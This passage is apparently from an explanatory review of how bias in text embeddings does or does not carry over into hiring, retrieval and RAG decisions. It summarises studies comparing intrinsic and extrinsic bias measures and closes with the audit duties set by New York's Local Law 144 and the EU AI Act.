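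*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that measures both retrieval quality and gender bias. It has 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles in five languages, 400 queries and 669 "twins" that differ from a profile only in gendered words, such as pronouns and job titles. These words affected some models much more than others of similar size, and models with better retrieval were not necessarily more biased. General benchmarks predicted retrieval quality poorly. On long project descriptions, Arctic Embed scored 0.07 higher in NDCG@10 than instruction-tuned models, although it scored 6 to 7 points lower on a general multilingual benchmark.

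The researchers work for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. They used a language model to write the profiles and rate how well each matched the queries. On 80 query-profile pairs, the model's ratings agreed with those of three people about as well as the people agreed with one another. The synthetic profiles used a smaller vocabulary than real ones, about 22,000 words compared with 33,000. An employer could use this test to shortlist embedding models, but should repeat the comparison on its own CVs.

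The auditor should check the ranking with a second measure closer to what recruiters see, such as the share of CVs that drop out of the top ten after a swap. A model that is better on bias and quality by both measures is a safe choice. If the measures disagree, the auditor should report the disagreement instead of averaging them into one score.

In the police study, text-embedding-3-small is less biased than four of the other five models on both measures. The bias results support Dutta's recommendation to switch to it from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, since the switch lowers bias magnitude by 67% and rank displacement by 71%. However, the study did not measure how well either model finds the right reports. The two measures rank text-embedding-3-small and ada-002 in opposite orders, so the choice between those two depends on how the police will use the scores. The model with less rank displacement would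 be better for investigators who read down a list. If the software instead flags every report above a fixed score, the agency should count how many reports cross that threshold when only the race changes, because neither measure does this.

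## Whether a bias in the vectors becomes a bias in decisions

Choosing the model with the lowest bias score protects people only if the score is connected to what happens to them. WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which means that it uses the embeddings alone. An extrinsic measure uses the results of a task or system, such as how often a classifier overlooks qualified women. Inferring harm from an intrinsic score takes four premises:

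1. The score measures something stable about the vectors.
2. Whatever it measures survives any further training.
3. The deployed system uses it.
4. That use leaves someone worse off.

An auditor who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴). Stability is doubtful for association tests, because their scores can change with the seed words or the sentence template. A low score is also weak evidence that a system is fair, because the system can treat people unfairly for reasons the score doesn't measure.

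### WEAT and the errors of finished systems

Researchers spent years reducing WEAT scores without checking whether this made any application fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, comparing WEAT scores with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors on Wikipedia or on tweets, then made them more or less biased in two ways. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, dropping sentences that fit a stereotype to lower the bias, or sentences that defied one to raise it. The other adjusted the finished vectors to move words closer together or further apart.

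After each change, they computed WEAT and trained a system to do a task with the frozen vectors. They then measured how the system's precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) differed between groups.

| Task | Language | Bias | Correlation between WEAT and the system's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | English | gender | moderate with word2vec, none with fastText |
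| Detecting hate speech | English | gender | none overall |
| Detecting hate speech | Spanish | gender | never positive, moderately negative for precision with fastText |
| Detecting hate speech | Spanish | migrants | no consistent trend |

For recall in English hate speech detection, bias in the vectors correlated positively with bias in decisions when the researchers had altered the finished vectors, but negatively when they had altered the training text. The choice of embedding algorithm could also reverse the bias in decisions. With unaltered fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

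The Spanish tests needed new word lists. In the existing translation, the nouns for both science and art were almost all grammatically feminine, like "ciencia" and "escultura", and words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together.

The paper's title is a little too strong, because WEAT did predict bias in the pronoun task with word2vec. That task and WEAT both depend on how common career words relate to gender, so WEAT may be informative when a system relies on the associations it measures. The effect size d is also a poor choice for predicting bias in applications, because it doesn't reflect how large the associations are. The study is strong evidence against using WEAT to judge whether an application has become fairer, but weaker evidence that associations in the vectors have no effect.

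### Does the bias survive further training?

Many systems fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning they train it further on their own task. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether biases in the language model RoBERTa carry over to the fine-tuned model. One task was to classify over 400,000 online biographies, without pronouns, into 28 occupations. The other was to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, the researchers subtracted a bias direction from the embeddings, added random noise to them, or replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

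These changes had little effect on the biases of the finished classifiers. After the subtraction, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. The gender gaps of a classifier trained from random weights correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained one. It had no pretrained bias, so its gaps must have come mostly from the biographies. In a regression, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in how often the classifier recognized women in that occupation relative to men. Reducing the pretrained bias by as much as the subtraction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

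However, balancing the biographies by gender hardly helped the pretrained model. The gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94, and Steed and colleagues report that their sizes also stayed fairly stable. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, because it could be that high even if balancing had halved every gap. Changing the data sometimes helped models without pretraining, so pretraining does seem to matter in some way that their intrinsic measure didn't capture.

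*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had found, by contrast, that reducing bias in a model also reduced it in a later task. It trains the whole model on one task with an objective that reduces bias, then replaces the final layer and fine-tunes the model on another task without further mitigation. The two results are compatible because subtracting a direction leaves most of the group information in place, while training the whole model can change much more of it.

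Alternatively, the intrinsic measures may have been flawed. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared CEAT, the version of WEAT that uses real sentences, with a probe-based measure called compression. Compression is the factor by which a probe's predictions from the vectors shorten a message listing everyone's gender. It is higher when the probe can learn to predict gender from few examples.

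The researchers reduced bias in the training data for two tasks, fine-tuned RoBERTa on that data, and measured bias in both the vectors and the task results. They then froze the model and retrained only its last layer on the original, biased data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in task bias that each intrinsic measure accounts for.

| Task bias | Compression | Compression, after retraining | CEAT | CEAT, after retraining |
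|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: gap between stereotypical and other sentences | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Occupations: total gap in recognizing men and women | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Compression was better than CEAT at revealing bias that could return. Training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation lowered the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining the last layer raised it to 0.70. Before that retraining, compression had fallen only from 4.12 to 3.57, which suggested that the model itself had changed little. CEAT was 0.22 for both the original model and the one trained on balanced data.

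The R² of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects one successful intervention, training with extra gender-swapped sentences, which lowered both compression and the gap. The models in the pronoun task fall into two clusters. Those trained with the extra sentences had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points. Orgad and colleagues also computed compression on the same texts as the task but CEAT on different ones, which they acknowledge may explain part of compression's advantage. Auditors therefore have good reason to run a probe on texts from the intended task, but no probe score establishes that a system uses the information the probe detects.

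### Language models that make the decision

Newer studies of language models disagree about whether internal associations predict decisions. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reported strong transfer from associations to decisions in four models. They used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked "he" than "she" to each occupation. They measured this both from the model's next-word probabilities and with multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

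The researchers argue that earlier studies missed the transfer of bias because their intrinsic and extrinsic measures didn't match. That is plausible, but using the same sentences and the same score for both measures makes a high correlation much easier to get. The correlation also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a prompt without examples. With that prompt, it was 17.1% for sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person but only 2.7% where the grammar determined whom it referred to.

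*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, gives better evidence of cause and effect because it changed the internal bias directly. The researchers retrained three small language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The researchers then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal records written out as text. Gender gaps narrowed in 24 of 27 comparisons when a simple classifier used the models' frozen embeddings, and in 23 of 27 when the models were fine-tuned as classifiers.

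Most of these improvements were small. With Llama's frozen embeddings, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 fell from 0.302 to 0.299. A classifier that used the original records without a language model had a gap of 0.326, so most of the disparity probably came from the income data. Removing a stereotype from the embeddings can't change the outcomes a classifier learns to predict.

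*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) found almost no transfer from status associations to decisions in a test with Chilean surnames. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, guessed the status of a person's school and university from the surname alone. They then scored profiles that were identical except for the surname for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The first column of the table shows how much more probability, in percentage points, each model gave to high status for elite surnames than for common ones.

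| Model | Status association | Difference in decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

For five models, the test ruled out a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, which is much stronger evidence than finding no significant effect. The correlation between the columns of raw scores was 0.20, but with only eight models its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship is still possible. The associations also had little variation in decisions to predict.

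These studies probably conflict less than their titles suggest. X's profiles gave the models four kinds of relevant evidence, while an ambiguous pronoun gives a model little to use besides the stereotype. Sivakumar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the bias was much smaller when the grammar determined the answer. An association seems most likely to affect a decision when the model has little relevant evidence, so an audit should include incomplete or borderline applications.

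### Ranking, classifying and retrieving

An embedding audit is most informative for a search that ranks CVs by frozen embeddings, because no further training changes the vectors and the system ranks by the same similarity that the auditor measures. If a name swap shifts a CV's similarity score, it therefore shifts the score used for ranking, although the shift may be too small to change the CV's position. Seshadri and colleagues' exclusion measure counts only the CVs that drop out of the top results. Its premise is that changing someone's demographic group should hardly affect their CV's relevance to a job, which is reasonable for most jobs.

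If a company trains a classifier on the embeddings, the labels matter at least as much as the vectors. Training on past ratings that favor men can make the classifier use gender information that a similarity search would not. Better data can also stop it from using that information. When Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's weights unchanged and trained only a classifier on gender-balanced biographies, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was just 0.15. An auditor has to test the trained classifier, and do so again whenever the company retrains it.

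The third use is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, found that a simple equation describes how bias passes through such a system:

output bias = s × retriever bias + language model bias + ε

Each bias is the share of results that favor one group minus the share that favor the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. The sensitivity s is how closely the language model follows the document, and ε covers other influences, such as an irrelevant document. With s = 0.5, ε = 0 and a language model bias of −0.2, a retriever with no bias still produces an output bias of −0.2. The retriever would need a bias of +0.4 to cancel it.

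For each of two topics, Kim and colleagues made 20 versions of a small embedding model with different biases and paired them with six language models. The bias in the answers changed roughly linearly with the bias in the embedding model for all six, but the slope varied. For Llama 405B to name equal numbers of men and women when asked about famous people, the embedding model needed a bias of 0.32 towards women. For balanced political answers, it needed a bias towards conservative documents of only 0.04 with Llama 405B, but 0.53 with Mistral. A company that picks the least biased embedding model may therefore not get the least biased answers.

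*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with and without retrieval. The models had to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer, or between a man and a woman who both fitted a description such as "a person whose work as a philosopher had impact". Negative scores mean the model favored liberal answers or men. Refusals, shown in brackets, count as zero.

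| Model | Politics, no retrieval | Politics, one document | Gender, no retrieval | Gender, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.073 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.255 | −0.791 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 (89%) | −0.165 (15.5%) | −0.032 (96.8%) | −0.673 (14.5%) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 (65.5%) | −0.32 (0%) | 0 (100%) | −0.782 (0.9%) |

For gender, retrieval turned a small preference for men in Llama and Qwen into a very large one. About 75% of the biographies in the collection were about men, compared with 90% of those the retriever ranked first. The experiment can't show how much of that increase came from the embeddings, because the men's biographies might have matched the questions better for other reasons. With five documents instead of one, the bias was lower in every model, but still at least 0.4 in favor of men.

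For politics, the collection was balanced, and retrieval more than halved the lean of Llama and Qwen. Gemma and Mistral appear more biased with retrieval only because they refused fewer questions. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered reduces their lean with retrieval from −0.91 to −0.20 for Gemma and from −0.65 to −0.32 for Mistral. These figures are rough, since the questions a model answers without retrieval may be unusual, but they show why an auditor should report refusals separately.

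The prompt told the models to answer "based on the CONTEXT", which probably made them follow the documents more closely than some real systems do. Zhao and colleagues also developed a method that reduced output bias in most settings by reordering the documents, without changing the embedding model. Any such correction has to be specific to the language model, because the models differed in how much weight they gave to documents in each position.

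### What New York and the EU require

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 5, 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to substantially assist or replace a hiring or promotion decision unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

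For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor calculates

scoring rate = share of a group's applicants who score above the median for all applicants

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest scoring rate of any group

The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool selects applicants instead of scoring them, the auditor uses the share selected. The city's rules call for data from the tool's actual use when there is enough of it. The law sets no minimum ratio.

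Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are above the median. The impact ratio for women is 40/60 = 0.67. Swapping the names could still leave the scores unchanged, for example if the job advertisement asks for unbroken employment and more of the women have taken time off. A tool could also lower every woman's score because of her name and still have an impact ratio of 1 if the women were better qualified. An embedding audit therefore can't replace the city's audit, but it can find discrimination that doesn't show up in the impact ratio.

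The law also doesn't require tests for age or disability. The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly, so the law covers a score only if it is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat an embedding-based ranking as one factor among several may not need an audit.

The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document the systems and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell candidates that it is in use. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone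 them to December 2, 2027.

An embedding audit could help a provider meet its duty to look for biases, particularly if it bought the embedding model from another company. But the Act's duties concern the whole hiring system, which may also extract data from résumés, apply filters and combine several scores. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit of more of this process. Language models write matched résumés that keep qualifications separate from demographic signals. Another language model turns the résumés and job descriptions into structured data, and a fine-tuned embedding model ranks the applicants. The audit measures the final ranking, so it can detect a bias that the language model introduces when it extracts the data, before the embedding step. Because the applicants are invented, an employer would still need its own hiring records to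 find out who gets interviews and jobs.
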